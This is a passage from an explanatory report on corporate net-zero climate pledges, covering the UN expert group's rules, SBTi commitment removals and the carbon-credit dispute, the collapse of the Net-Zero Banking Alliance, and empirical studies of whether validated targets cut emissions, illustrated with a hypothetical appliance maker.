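Some of the group's rules concern conduct that outsiders can check before any target falls due. A company cannot claim to be net zero while it builds or invests in new fossil fuel supply. It also cannot lobby against ambitious climate policy, directly or through a trade association. It should publish its memberships, press its associations to support climate action and be prepared to leave if they refuse. A membership list is easy to check, although people will disagree about whether an amendment weakens a climate law. Rules like these could also apply to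 a pledge with no final date, such as an AI developer's promise to invest in safety research, because outsiders can detect a breach without waiting for a deadline.

The group left some of its demands open-ended. It set deadlines for closing coal power plants, 2030 in OECD countries and 2040 elsewhere, but gave no year by which companies had to end oil and gas production. Instead it urged the UN's climate science panel and the International Energy Agency to define phase-out dates for all fossil fuels. It also required each pledge to represent a "fair share" of the global effort but offered no formula for calculating one, so two companies could interpret the phrase very differently and both claim to comply.

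### Duties for the alliances

Many companies made their pledges through alliances, which set membership criteria and publicised the results. These included Race to Zero and the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, which brought together groups of banks, insurers and investors. The expert group observed that many such initiatives tracked their members' progress imperfectly and that few had a clear way to remove members who failed to meet their commitments. Recommendation 8 therefore gave the alliances their own duties.

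An alliance should provide a reporting template, check that each member has supplied all the relevant information, and publish an overall assessment of its members' performance every year through the UN portal. If a member falls short, the alliance should first try to bring it back into compliance and, if that fails, remove it through a transparent process.

The alliance should also accept complaints from the public and investigate non-compliance itself. This would matter most when a member's own reports were misleading. A campaigner who found that Brackwell had left a factory out of its accounts could take the evidence to the alliance, which would have to review it.

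An alliance has reasons to be lenient, since removing a member makes it smaller and may discourage other companies from joining. The expert group told alliances to include independent experts in their governance and to avoid conflicts of interest, or even the appearance of them. The same issue arose within the expert group, because one of its members, Günther Thallinger of the insurer Allianz, chaired the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, which the new duties would cover. However, the group's members served in a personal capacity, and someone who ran an alliance would have known what such duties involved in practice.

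Recommendation 8 would still let a cautious alliance postpone hard decisions. The group did not specify how many missed targets, or how long a delay, should lead to removal. It wanted alliances to eventually require independent evaluation of members' reports, but let each alliance choose when. Removal is also a weak threat to a company that no longer values its membership, because the company can resign first.

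### Why the group wanted regulation

Even a strict alliance has no authority over companies that never join. The group noted that two thirds of the largest listed companies had no net-zero pledge in 2022, and that only some of those with a pledge had joined an independent initiative. Most privately held companies and state-owned enterprises had no net-zero target.

The group also worried about competition. If Brackwell pays for electric paint ovens and raises its prices to cover the cost, a rival with gas ovens and no target can undercut it. A voluntary system can therefore leave companies that act on their pledges at a disadvantage. A rule that covered both firms would remove the rival's advantage.

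A further reason was that voluntary promises are hard to verify and enforce. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier had argued that investors, customers and the press could do much of a regulator's work. NewClimate Institute concluded the opposite from its study of 25 companies, and advised regulators not to rely on pressure from consumers and shareholders. Its evidence shows that such pressure had failed to produce clear pledges by early 2022, although critics had only begun to assess them systematically.

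In Recommendation 10, the group called on governments to regulate net-zero pledges, transition plans and disclosure, starting with the companies that emit the most, including private and state-owned companies, which stock market rules often don't cover. Countries and regions that were phasing in some form of mandatory sustainability reporting accounted for nearly half of the world economy, but their requirements differed. The group proposed an international task force to help regulators align them.

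The group wanted voluntary schemes to continue. It expected them to try out better practices, which standards bodies could turn into common rules and governments could then make compulsory. McKenna's example was Canada's national carbon price, which built on schemes in several provinces and had public support from major companies. The group was more hopeful than Trexler and Schendler, who had feared that company targets would delay climate policy. The Canadian case shows that voluntary action can support regulation, but it is only one example, and McKenna was the environment minister at the time.

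### How companies measured up

On 15 November 2022, a week after the launch, Net Zero Tracker compared its data with the new recommendations. It counted 799 large listed companies with net-zero targets, up from 617 a year earlier. Around half of these had an interim target, and just under two thirds had a published plan. More than three quarters of major companies had some way of reporting progress. Only a minority of the targets covered all three scopes, and about a quarter of companies with targets did not specify which emissions they covered. The researchers saw no significant improvement on carbon credits over the year.

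Across all 2,000 companies, including those with no net-zero pledge, the share with an interim target had risen from 16 to 20 per cent in twelve months, and the share with a plan from 15 to 24 per cent. Companies had made these changes before the UN report appeared, so the report can't have caused them.

These figures probably overstate how many companies met the UN rules. A company with a single target for 2030 counted as having an interim target, although the expert group also wanted targets for 2025 and 2035. The tracker had no systematic data on lobbying, deforestation or plans to phase out fossil fuels. Even so, its researchers concluded that the vast majority of companies, cities and regions fell short of the minimum criteria.

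The expert group's ban on new supply was most demanding for the oil, gas and coal industry, where net-zero targets were spreading quickly. Net Zero Tracker found that 75 of the 114 largest fossil fuel companies had such targets in May 2023, up from 51 in June 2022. It judged the targets to be deeply misaligned with the UN criteria.

NewClimate Institute published its second Monitor about three months after the UN report, when few companies could have responded to the UN rules. The companies it examined in depth had committed to cut their value chain emissions by 15 per cent by 2030, or 21 per cent on the most generous reading, while the world needed a cut of 43 per cent. Both figures are lower than the 23 per cent in the first edition, but that doesn't show that companies had weakened their targets, because the institute changed its sample over the years. It covered 55 companies in four editions,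 according to its *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026).

Guterres asked for a review of progress two years after the report. The review, the UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2024), appeared at the COP29 climate conference in Baku in November 2024. In Africa Science News' *UN High-Level Expert Group Chair issues progress report*, McKenna pointed to leading organisations as evidence that credible net-zero commitments were achievable. Such examples show that the rules could be followed, but not how many companies followed them. At the same conference, according to the United Nations, Guterres urged all companies, cities and other non-state bodies to produce accountable transition plans within a year, which the expert group had already asked for in 2022.

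By 2025 some of the group's ideas had become more widely accepted. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that companies and standard setters were increasingly aware of what a credible climate strategy required. But none of the 20 companies it studied in detail had a strategy of even "reasonable" integrity. The institute now considered emissions targets inadequate on their own, because gaps in disclosure and questionable accounting made it hard to tell what a target meant or whether a company was moving towards it.

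## 2023 to 2025: missed deadlines, withdrawals and disputes over the validator

On 2 November 2022, the SBTi announced that it would start naming companies that had promised to set a target but never submitted one. Six days later, the UN expert group told alliances to remove members that broke their commitments.

A company that signed the SBTi's commitment letter had 24 months to submit a target. The SBTi used to delete companies that missed this deadline from its online register, so the register no longer showed that they had made a commitment. From 31 January 2023, it kept them on the register with the label "commitment removed".

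Under the SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022), Brackwell would have had until 31 July 2024 to submit a target if it had signed its letter on 20 July 2022. Submitting by then would have kept the commitment active while the SBTi checked the target, so a slow review could not have made Brackwell late. Signing a second letter would not have reset the deadline, and the SBTi no longer granted extensions case by case. A company that lost its commitment could not make the same one again, but it could still submit a target, and the label would change once the SBTi approved the target.

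A company receives the label if it misses the deadline, fails validation, withdraws or merges with another firm. Companies that disliked the new policy could leave before it took effect, and the SBTi would delete their entries as it had under the old policy. Companies whose deadlines had already passed had until 31 July 2023 to leave.

The SBTi planned to apply the first labels in March 2023 to commitments that had expired in February. In August, after the extra time for older commitments had ended, edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* counted more than 100 labelled companies, including Amazon. The SBTi hoped the label would discourage companies from making promises they did not intend to act on. It later reported that the label had prompted some companies to submit targets, but did not say how many of them would have done so anyway.

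### The removals of March 2024

A larger group of removals came from Business Ambition for 1.5°C, a campaign that ran from June 2019 to October 2021. Some companies promised only a near-term target, while others also promised a net-zero target. The SBTi published its net-zero standard on the day the campaign closed, so the companies that promised net-zero targets did so before the rules were final. The SBTi gave them until 31 January 2024, two years after it began checking targets against the standard.

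On 7 March 2024, the SBTi marked 239 companies' net-zero commitments as removed after the companies missed a deadline for submitting a target. Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024) named the four best-known companies. The removals did not show that any company had missed an emissions target, because the SBTi had not checked their emissions against one. About 60 per cent of the 239 still had near-term targets in place, and Microsoft and Procter & Gamble both pointed to near-term targets that the SBTi had validated.

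edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* described Microsoft and Unilever as "retracting" their commitments, although both said they were still pursuing their goals.

Reported totals also differ, mainly because they count different things. Most come from SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), the campaign's final report.

| Figure | What it counts |
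|---|---|
| 1,045 | Companies that joined the campaign |
| 971 | Companies the SBTi analysed, leaving out mergers, some withdrawals and firms waiting for guidance on their industry |
| 818 | Companies with at least one target set or under review |
| 590 | Companies that had promised a net-zero target |
| 351 | Companies that had promised a net-zero target and had set one or had one under review |
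| 284 | Companies that lost a commitment of either kind |
| 239 | Companies that lost a net-zero commitment |

The 818 and the 284 add up to more than 971 because a company could keep a near-term target and lose its net-zero commitment, so at least 131 companies must appear in both counts. *1.5°C Targets* (Berruti, Hatch and Leitheiser, 2024) used the total of 284, while BNN Bloomberg reported 239 out of 590, which matches the table.

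The final report counts 235 companies with net-zero commitments among the 284, and the rest with near-term ones, but the accompanying notice, *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024), puts the net-zero figure at 239. SBTi warns in the report that its numbers are a snapshot and that the data have limitations, but does not explain the difference.

### Why companies missed the deadline

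The most widely quoted explanation is scope 3. In February 2024 the SBTi surveyed the campaign's participants, and 54 per cent of those who answered called scope 3 a barrier to setting a net-zero target, while 53 per cent cited unknowns in future technology. The survey happened to have 239 respondents, the same as the number of companies that had lost their commitments, but they were not the same group, and 84 per cent of the respondents had some kind of target.

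The SBTi sent a separate form to companies that had missed the deadline, and 62 replied. The most common reason for missing it, chosen by 20, was that the standard had not existed when they made their promise. Doubts about achieving the target and the difficulty of scope 3 came next. Some companies had lost track of their commitment when staff left. At least one was updating its near-term target and did not realise that its net-zero commitment was about to expire.

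The complaint about the late standard is weak on its own, because companies had two years to respond once the SBTi began checking targets. Unilever had a better case because, according to edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?*, it had taken a climate plan to its shareholders before the standard appeared. The plan used the UN climate science panel's definition of net zero, and the SBTi then adopted a different one.

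Scope 3 is hard partly because companies depend on other firms' data. In SBTi's *Catalyzing Value Chain Decarbonization* (2023), a survey of 230 organisations, 85 per cent of those that had measured their scope 3 emissions said access to data was a problem. Only 6 per cent of the emissions factors they used, the figures that convert purchases into tonnes of emissions, came from suppliers.

Brackwell might estimate the emissions from its steel by multiplying what it spends on steel by the industry's average emissions per dollar. The estimate would not change if its supplier installed a cleaner furnace, but Brackwell's reported emissions would rise if the price of steel rose.

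Companies also worried about failing in public. In the same survey, 67 per cent said that low confidence in their ability to cut scope 3 emissions discouraged them from setting a target, and 43 per cent said that missing a target had greater consequences than not setting one. Under the old practice of quiet deletion, a company with these worries could let its promise lapse with almost no consequences. The label made lapsing more damaging, but did nothing to reassure companies that feared missing a target later.

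### Empty promises or departing allies

The removals may mean that the deadline exposed empty promises. Of the 62 companies that explained themselves, 92 per cent said they still intended to submit a target. Trellis followed up in 2025 and reported in *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* that only 17 of the 239 had since had a net-zero target validated, among them Gap and British American Tobacco. Fourteen had near-term targets validated. Others may have had targets under review, on which the SBTi does not comment.

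The opposing reading is that a rigid rule pushed out companies that were still cutting emissions. Unilever kept its goal of net zero by 2039, and the French retailer Carrefour had its interim targets validated by another body, the ACT Initiative. Success rates also varied by industry. In the campaign, 107 of 116 professional services firms and 31 of 32 retailers set targets, compared with two of six airlines. Some airlines complained that the SBTi had no suitable guidance for them. These groups are small, but differences in sincerity seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between industries.

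Still, "pushed out" exaggerates what happened. Berruti and colleagues reported that around ten companies had recently withdrawn from the SBTi, mostly over its methods. The SBTi told Trellis that net-zero target submissions had more than doubled in 2024 and grown by nearly 30 per cent so far in 2025.

The alternatives were also easier to satisfy. Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had signed the Amazon-led Climate Pledge, which sets no limit on offsets. According to an investor group's review, Carrefour's net-zero targets leave out scope 3. Neither Trellis nor the SBTi compared the emissions of companies that lost their commitments with those of companies that kept them, so the claim that the first group was still cutting emissions depends largely on those companies' own statements.

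The charge of empty promises best fits the roughly 95 companies that lost a net-zero commitment and had no near-term target. The other 140 or so had already submitted near-term targets, the part of the promise that outsiders could check soonest, so losing the commitment shows only that they had no approved plan for the distant goal. The SBTi's explanation is that near-term targets match the periods over which businesses plan, while few companies have a strategy that reaches to 2050. This is some evidence for asking for interim targets first, even from a company unsure how it will reach its final goal.

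### The dispute over carbon credits

On 9 April 2024, a month after the removals, the SBTi's board announced a decision that would make scope 3 targets easier to meet (SBTi, 2024). Companies would be able to use "environmental attribute certificates", a category that includes carbon credits, towards these targets. The board promised to limit their use and to produce draft rules by July. It said that the SBTi would leave checks on the quality of credits to other organisations.

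The change could have made a large difference to Brackwell. Its scope 3 target requires a cut of about 166,000 tonnes by 2030. At an invented price of $10 a credit, the company could cover that amount for $1.66 million a year without redesigning its washing machines. The board had not yet said what limits it would set, and they might have allowed only part of this.

The SBTi's staff objected first to the procedure. In December 2023, the board had approved a five-step process for changing a standard: research, drafting, public consultation, approval by an independent Technical Council and adoption by the board. In Trellis' *Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff* (2024), employees wrote that the board had consulted neither them nor the council. They had given the board a summary of the responses to a call for evidence on the certificates but were still analysing them, so the research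 step was unfinished when the board announced adoption.

In another letter, which Grist obtained, dozens of employees objected to the decision itself. They implied that it could turn the SBTi into a "greenwashing platform" and called on the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the board members who had supported it to resign. NewClimate Institute (2024) pointed out that the decision contradicted the UN expert group's rule against counting credits towards interim targets. It calculated that offsetting scope 3 emissions could entirely cancel out most companies' climate commitments.

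The decision also had supporters. María Mendiluce, who led the We Mean Business Coalition, one of the SBTi's partner organisations, argued that it would bring investment into companies' supply chains and money for climate projects in poorer countries. The removals in March gave the board's position some practical support, because many companies had just said they could not manage scope 3. But when a company buys credits because it cannot cut its emissions, those emissions remain. Amaral told Just Food that companies could not "buy their way out of acting".

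The board retreated within days, adding a clarification on 12 April that no standard had changed and that any change would follow the full procedure. A week later, SBTi (2024) described the original statement as a "strategic steer" and regretted that it had been "open to misinterpretation". That account is hard to reconcile with the original wording, in which the SBTi "has decided" to extend the use of certificates.

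Sustainability Beat (2024) reported in early July that Amaral would leave at the end of the month, for what he said were personal reasons. On 30 July the SBTi published its review of the evidence. According to Linklaters' *SBTi decision on use of carbon offsets to tackle Scope 3 emissions* (2024), the studies suggested that various types of carbon credit did not deliver the benefits claimed for them, although the SBTi called the findings mixed. In a discussion paper published the same day, the SBTi ruled out letting companies count credits from projects outside their value chains towards their targets, according to NewClimate Institute (2024).

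The ban therefore survived, and Gilles Dufrasne of Carbon Market Watch told AFP (*Carbon credits 'ineffective', says corporate climate watchdog*, 2024) that the papers proved the staff's work was unbiased. But the written procedure had not stopped the board from announcing a decision, and it took a public revolt to block it. WWF, one of the SBTi's founders, said the episode had damaged the organisation's credibility.

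### Who pays the validator

The dispute drew attention to the SBTi's donors. The Bezos Earth Fund, the philanthropy of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, had given it $18 million in 2021. In March 2024, a month before the board's statement, the fund held a two-day meeting in London with the role of offsets on the agenda. The Guardian's *Why climate experts are wary of the Bezos Earth Fund* (2024) reports that leading figures from the offsetting industry were invited, and that the fund had given at least $45 million to carbon market projects. According to one projection, the rule change would be worth at least $19 billion to that market.

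Juliette de Grandpré, who sat on one of the SBTi's advisory groups, found it "hard not to see a link" between the meeting and the decision. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Grist, the fund's representatives used the meeting, which SBTi board members attended, to urge the SBTi to allow offsets. The fund denied any involvement in the decision and said that some board members had supported carbon markets before the statement. Even if the report is right that the fund lobbied for the change, that does not establish that the board acted because of the lobbying. The SBTi labelled Amazon's own commitment "removed" in 2023, although SBTi's *How we are funded* lists Amazon among its past core funders.

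The Bezos grant ended in early 2025. Weston reports in *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group* that the fund and the IKEA Foundation had supplied 61 per cent of the SBTi's funding the year before. Doreen Stabinsky, a member of the Technical Council, saw the decision as an attempt to please President Trump. Both organisations said that a three-year grant had simply expired. By March 2025 the SBTi listed only the IKEA Foundation as a core funder, which left it less exposed to Bezos but more dependent on a single donor.

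Fees create a different conflict of interest, because companies pay the body that decides whether to approve their targets. Fees supplied 24.6 per cent of the SBTi's income in 2024, down from the 48 per cent that Robiou du Pont and colleagues reported for 2023. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Science Based Targets Initiative* shows £5.59 million from trading in 2024 against spending of £9.88 million. If nearly all of that trading income was validation fees, as its matching share of total income suggests, fees would have covered little more than half of the SBTi's costs. Without donors, the SBTi would have to charge more, shrink or attract more applicants, which stricter rules make harder.

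The SBTi had begun to address this before the dispute. SBTi's *Corporate climate action gets a boost with upgrade to target validation* (2023) announced that it would separate checking targets from writing standards. The charity writes the standards, and a company, SBTi Services Limited, checks targets against them. SBTi's *Validation services* describes the company as a distinct legal entity that operates independently. SBTi's *Conflict of interest statement* lists separate policies for the staff and governing bodies of each organization, and a person with a conflict may have to step aside from a decision.

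However, the charity owns the company outright, and SBTi said the company would donate all its profits to the charity. The separation makes it harder for someone writing a standard to favour a particular applicant, but the charity still has a financial interest in the number of applicants. The separation also would not have prevented the April 2024 dispute, which was about the rules themselves and began with the charity's board.

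### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, convened by the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. They also had to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining, starting with the most polluting industries, and report every year. The alliance grew to more than 140 banks.

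Republican officials in the United States argued that banks might be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by jointly promising to reduce their financing of fossil fuels. In October 2022, attorneys general from 19 states demanded documents from six large American banks about their role in the alliance. Between early December 2024 and early January 2025, in the weeks after Trump's election victory, the six largest American banks left, beginning with Goldman Sachs and ending with JPMorgan Chase. They generally said they would continue to pursue their own climate goals and did not blame politicians, but the investigations and the timing together make a strong case that political and legal pressure drove them out.

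Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members relaxed the requirement to align their targets with 1.5°C, but HSBC still left in July and Barclays in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. In October 2025 the members voted to end the alliance as a membership body, and it closed, though its guidance on targets remained available to any bank.

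The UN expert group wanted alliances to threaten members with expulsion, but that threat had no effect here because the members had left on their own. A bank that left could keep its 2030 target, but it no longer had to report under common rules. The SBTi's system was less exposed to the antitrust argument, because a company that submits its own target for validation makes no agreement with its competitors.

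## What happened to emissions and to companies that missed targets

The SBTi's removals in March 2024 concerned companies that had failed to submit a target, not companies that had set one and missed it. Researchers could study large numbers of the second group only after many early targets fell due in 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Together these companies accounted for about 5 per cent of the world's annual emissions.

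The study used targets from CDP's annual questionnaire that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. On average, the targets required a cut of about 24 per cent. A company did not need a net-zero pledge or the SBTi's approval to be included, so the findings are about dated targets in general.

| | Met the target | Missed it | Stopped reporting on it |
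|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 (60.8%) | 88 (8.5%) | 320 (30.7%) |
| Issued a press release on the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome covered in the news | 48 | 3 | 0 |

A company in the last column might have announced its target in 2016, reported progress for two years and then left the target out of its answers to CDP. The count of 320 is probably too low. It excludes companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, and a company that met one target but quietly dropped another counts as having met its target.

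Some of the 320 companies had replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and as a group they cut emissions about as fast as the companies that met their targets. But many seem to have dropped a target they were going to miss. For the companies with a target for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the emissions reported for 2020 and found that 63.2 per cent would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320, the total missing their targets would be about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 per cent. The pandemic explains little of the missing reporting, because only 15 per cent of these companies stopped reporting in 2020 itself.

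In the energy industry, only two companies admitted missing a target, but about 39 per cent stopped reporting on theirs. Counting only admitted failures would make the industry look unusually reliable.

The 633 successes also call for some caution, because companies reported their own progress and the pandemic cut many firms' output in 2020, the year the targets fell due. Brackwell, whose factories closed for part of that year, could have met a modest target without changing how it makes washing machines.

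### The missing penalty

Jiang and colleagues also tested part of Esty and de Arriba-Sellier's claim that public pressure can substitute for a regulator. They looked for unusual share price movements over three-day periods when CDP released the 2020 results to investors, when companies published their sustainability reports, and when the news media covered an outcome. They found no significant reaction to any of these events.

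They then compared companies that had missed their targets with companies that had met them, before and after the results came out. The companies that missed did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse media coverage of their environmental record or lower environmental scores from two rating providers, except that one of the providers, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

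Few people could have known about the failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the shortfall. Sixteen used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the others, a reader would have had to compare the target with the emissions figures to see that the company had missed it.

The news media reported three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, all of which the companies had admitted in their own reports. The failures at Kraft Heinz and FedEx appeared in headlines. Over roughly the next two weeks of trading, their shares did about 5.8 and 4.2 per cent worse than expected, respectively, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares. But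 they suggest that publicity can bring a penalty, and that the penalty falls on companies honest enough to admit a failure.

Companies benefited from announcing targets. The news media covered the original announcements of 89 companies but the outcomes of only 51. After an announcement, a company's long-term media sentiment and environmental scores improved significantly, although its share price did not. A company could therefore gain a better reputation by setting a target and keep that reputation after missing the target. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that some of these companies had noticed the lack of consequences and announced targets they did not intend to meet.

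The test for penalties included only 88 admitted failures, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it did not cover customers, employees or lenders. The researchers checked whether investors had reacted earlier, made allowances for the pandemic or ignored emissions in industries where they matter little, but none of these explained the result.

Mandatory environmental disclosure did not ensure that companies reported on their targets. Companies in countries with such rules or a carbon price were less likely to report that they had met their targets, mainly because more of them stopped reporting on the targets. They may have faced more pressure and preferred silence to admitting failure. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have claimed successes that nobody checked. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier draft by Lu, Kim and Jiang, proposes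 fixed dates for announcing results, like the dates on which companies announce their earnings. Journalists and investors would then know when a result was due and could ask why it had not appeared.

### Why volunteers are hard to study

Even a company that meets its target might have made the same cuts without one. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) notes that the SBTi reported larger emissions cuts between 2015 and 2021 at companies with its targets than at other companies. That comparison can't show that the targets caused the difference, because companies choose whether to apply. An SBTi survey of 171 companies is even weaker evidence, because it relies on companies' own accounts.

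Sun and colleagues found that larger and more profitable companies, and those with better environmental scores, were more likely to adopt science-based targets. They also cite Giesekam and co-authors, who found that companies had met many such targets within the year of approval. A company is unlikely to replace its boilers in a few months, so some of these targets probably included cuts that were already under way.

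Researchers use two main techniques to deal with this. The first, matching, pairs each company with a target with a similar company without one. Brackwell's match might be another appliance maker with similar sales, profits and past emissions.

The second technique, difference-in-differences, compares how the two companies' emissions change. Suppose Brackwell's emissions fall by 12 per cent in the three years after the SBTi approves its target, while its match's fall by 8 per cent. The target's estimated effect is the difference, 4 percentage points. This assumes that Brackwell would also have cut emissions by 8 per cent without a target. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two companies' emissions moved in parallel before the approval.

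Neither technique fully removes the problem. Brackwell's directors might decide to replace the gas ovens and then apply for a target because they know they can meet it. If no database records that decision, researchers can't match on it, and their estimate of the target's effect will include cuts the directors had already planned.

*The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) reports that the average company's footprint grew by about 6 per cent a year across the full sample, while the footprint of companies with SBTi-approved targets shrank by about 4 per cent. The paper's difference-in-differences estimate of the target's effect is an extra cut of only 1.26 per cent a year in emissions per dollar of revenue. The two comparisons may not use quite the same measure of emissions, but most of the 10-point gap seems to come from selection, that is, from differences between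 the companies that had approved targets and those that did not.

### Effects of validated targets

An extra cut of 1.26 per cent a year would add up to a useful reduction of about 12 per cent over ten years. But the SBTi's minimum rate for 1.5°C requires 42 per cent over the same period, so most of the cuts would have to come from changes the company would have made anyway or from stronger measures.

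Coqueret and colleagues used data on more than 22,000 companies from 2014 to 2023. The main weakness of their study is its use of emissions per dollar of revenue, which fall when a company raises its prices, even if its factories emit as much as before. Comparing companies corrects for a general rise in prices, but not for one that happens to be larger among companies with targets. Approved targets also predicted faster cuts in total emissions, but only among companies that reported their own figures, not among those whose emissions a data provider had estimated. The researchers attribute this difference to the providers' models, which rely heavily on past accounts and give little weight to targets.

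Sun and colleagues measured total scope 1 and 2 emissions, which avoids the problem with prices. They matched 377 companies that had adopted science-based targets with 377 that had not, using data from 2011 to 2021. Companies with targets emitted about 10 per cent less than expected. Adjusting for changes in sales, staff numbers and other characteristics reduced the estimate to about 8.5 per cent, which was just short of statistical significance.

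A second matching method, which kept only 172 of the companies with targets, gave a statistically significant reduction of about 9 per cent. The two estimates are nearly the same size and differ mainly in whether the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The largest effect in the main analysis, a fall of about 52 per cent five years after adoption, is based on only six companies. Most of the others had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, and the data ended too soon to show much of an effect.

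The gains may also have gone to companies that already had relatively low emissions. Sun and colleagues found that the 20 or 25 per cent of companies with the lowest emissions in their industry cut emissions more after adopting a target than the rest did. The worst performers showed no such improvement. This result depends partly on the cut-off, because with a stricter one of 10 per cent, they found no difference for either group in their main analysis.

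*The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) reports a clearer effect. Companies reduced their emissions significantly after adopting a science-based target, but only after several years, and their profits did not suffer. A delay is plausible because manufacturers need time to order and install new equipment. But only the earliest adopters have had targets for that long, and they may have been more committed than the companies that joined later, when targets had become common in corporate publicity.

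Schüder and co-authors covered more companies with targets over a later period and separated the scopes. They used matching to compare 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia between 2015 and 2024, and followed companies for up to four years after they joined the SBTi. Scope 1 emissions improved, and a difference-in-differences check gave similar results. They found no measurable effect on scope 3 emissions. A company like Brackwell, with nine tenths of its emissions in scope 3, would therefore see an improvement in only a small part of its footprint.

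The scope 3 result may mean that companies did little about emissions from their suppliers and customers, or that they made cuts the data could not show. Estimates based on spending, like the one for Brackwell's steel, don't reflect a supplier's improvements. In the database that Coqueret and colleagues used, 96 per cent of the scope 3 figures were estimates.

### Certificates that change the accounts

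For scope 2, Schüder and co-authors found an improvement under only one of two accounting methods. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the local power grid. The market-based method reflects the electricity contracts and certificates the company has bought.

A renewable energy certificate is proof that a generator has produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The generator can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, and the buyer can then report one megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as renewable. Suppose all of Brackwell's 60,000 tonnes of scope 2 emissions come from electricity. If it buys enough certificates from an old wind farm to cover all the electricity it uses, its market-based scope 2 emissions fall to zero.

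The wind farm produces as much power as before, and so do the coal and gas plants on the same grid. Brackwell's factories use the same amount of electricity, so its location-based figure stays at 60,000 tonnes. But its reported scope 1 and 2 emissions have fallen from 100,000 tonnes to 40,000. If its target uses the market-based figure, Brackwell has met its promise to halve emissions, with 10,000 tonnes to spare, without keeping any carbon dioxide out of the air.

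If Brackwell signs a long contract for renewable power that allows a developer to finance a new wind farm, the grid may become cleaner. As with carbon credits, the purchase helps only if it is additional. The market-based figure can be zero whether or not the purchase is additional, so an outsider can't tell from that figure whether it helped. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Bjørn, Lloyd and others warned that renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of science-based targets.

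One would expect the scope 2 results to split this way if companies had mostly bought certificates or green contracts, but the split doesn't prove that they did. A company that replaces gas ovens with electric ones lowers its scope 1 emissions but uses more electricity, which raises its location-based scope 2 emissions and could cancel out savings elsewhere. The improvement in scope 1 is better evidence of real cuts, because electricity certificates can't reduce the emissions a company reports from its own ovens and vans.

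Coen, Herman and Pegram (2023), in *Market Masquerades?*, also found a difference between the scopes, but a less encouraging one. They studied companies in the FTSE 100, which tracks the largest firms on the London stock market, from 2011 to 2021. They gave each company points for taking part in up to 18 climate initiatives, such as the SBTi, CDP and internal carbon prices, and checked whether its emissions per pound of sales fell as its points increased.

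Scope 1 emissions showed little or no improvement. Companies tended to perform worse in the year they joined an initiative. The only sign of a benefit was weak and appeared after four years, for internal measures. Scope 2 emissions improved in some cases, but the scoring for scope 2 gave extra weight to RE100, whose members promise to use only renewable electricity, so certificate purchases may account for some of the gain.

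The study provides little evidence about validated targets in particular, because it combines very different activities into one score. A company earned points for selling environmentally designed products as well as for having its targets checked. Companies may also have joined initiatives because their emissions had begun to attract criticism, which would make the initiatives look harmful. A fall in sales also raises emissions per pound of sales even if a company's emissions stay the same. These factors may explain why Coen and colleagues found almost nothing in scope 1 while Schüder and co-authors, who looked only at the SBTi, found an improvement.

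### Long-term pledges

*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examined long-term net-zero targets at 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries. The number of companies with such a target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. The count includes all long-term net-zero targets, whether or not an outside body had approved them or the company had also set an interim target.

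The study matched companies on market value, emissions, the quality of their climate management, region and industry, which left 906 firms. It then used difference-in-differences to compare changes in emissions between companies with and without pledges. After a company announced its pledge, its emissions generally fell relative to those of its matches, particularly after two or three years, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Better data on emissions per unit of physical output, available for about 200 companies, suggested a larger fall. That sample was too small for matching, so the companies with and without pledges may have differed from the start.

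Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at how companies managed climate issues, since a firm can change its management practices sooner than its factories. They used 13 indicators that a data provider had compiled from public documents. Companies with pledges made more progress on the harder practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price. On basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, companies without pledges caught up, so pledges appeared to have no effect or even a negative one.

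Progress on harder practices often began in the year before the announcement, especially among companies that pledged in 2021. This raises the selection problem again, because a board that has already started to take climate change seriously may announce a pledge as part of that shift. The pledge may then help sustain the shift. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that long-term pledges are neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative. Most of the pledges were only a few years old when the data ended, so the study can't show whether the small falls in emissions will grow.

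### Interim targets on their own

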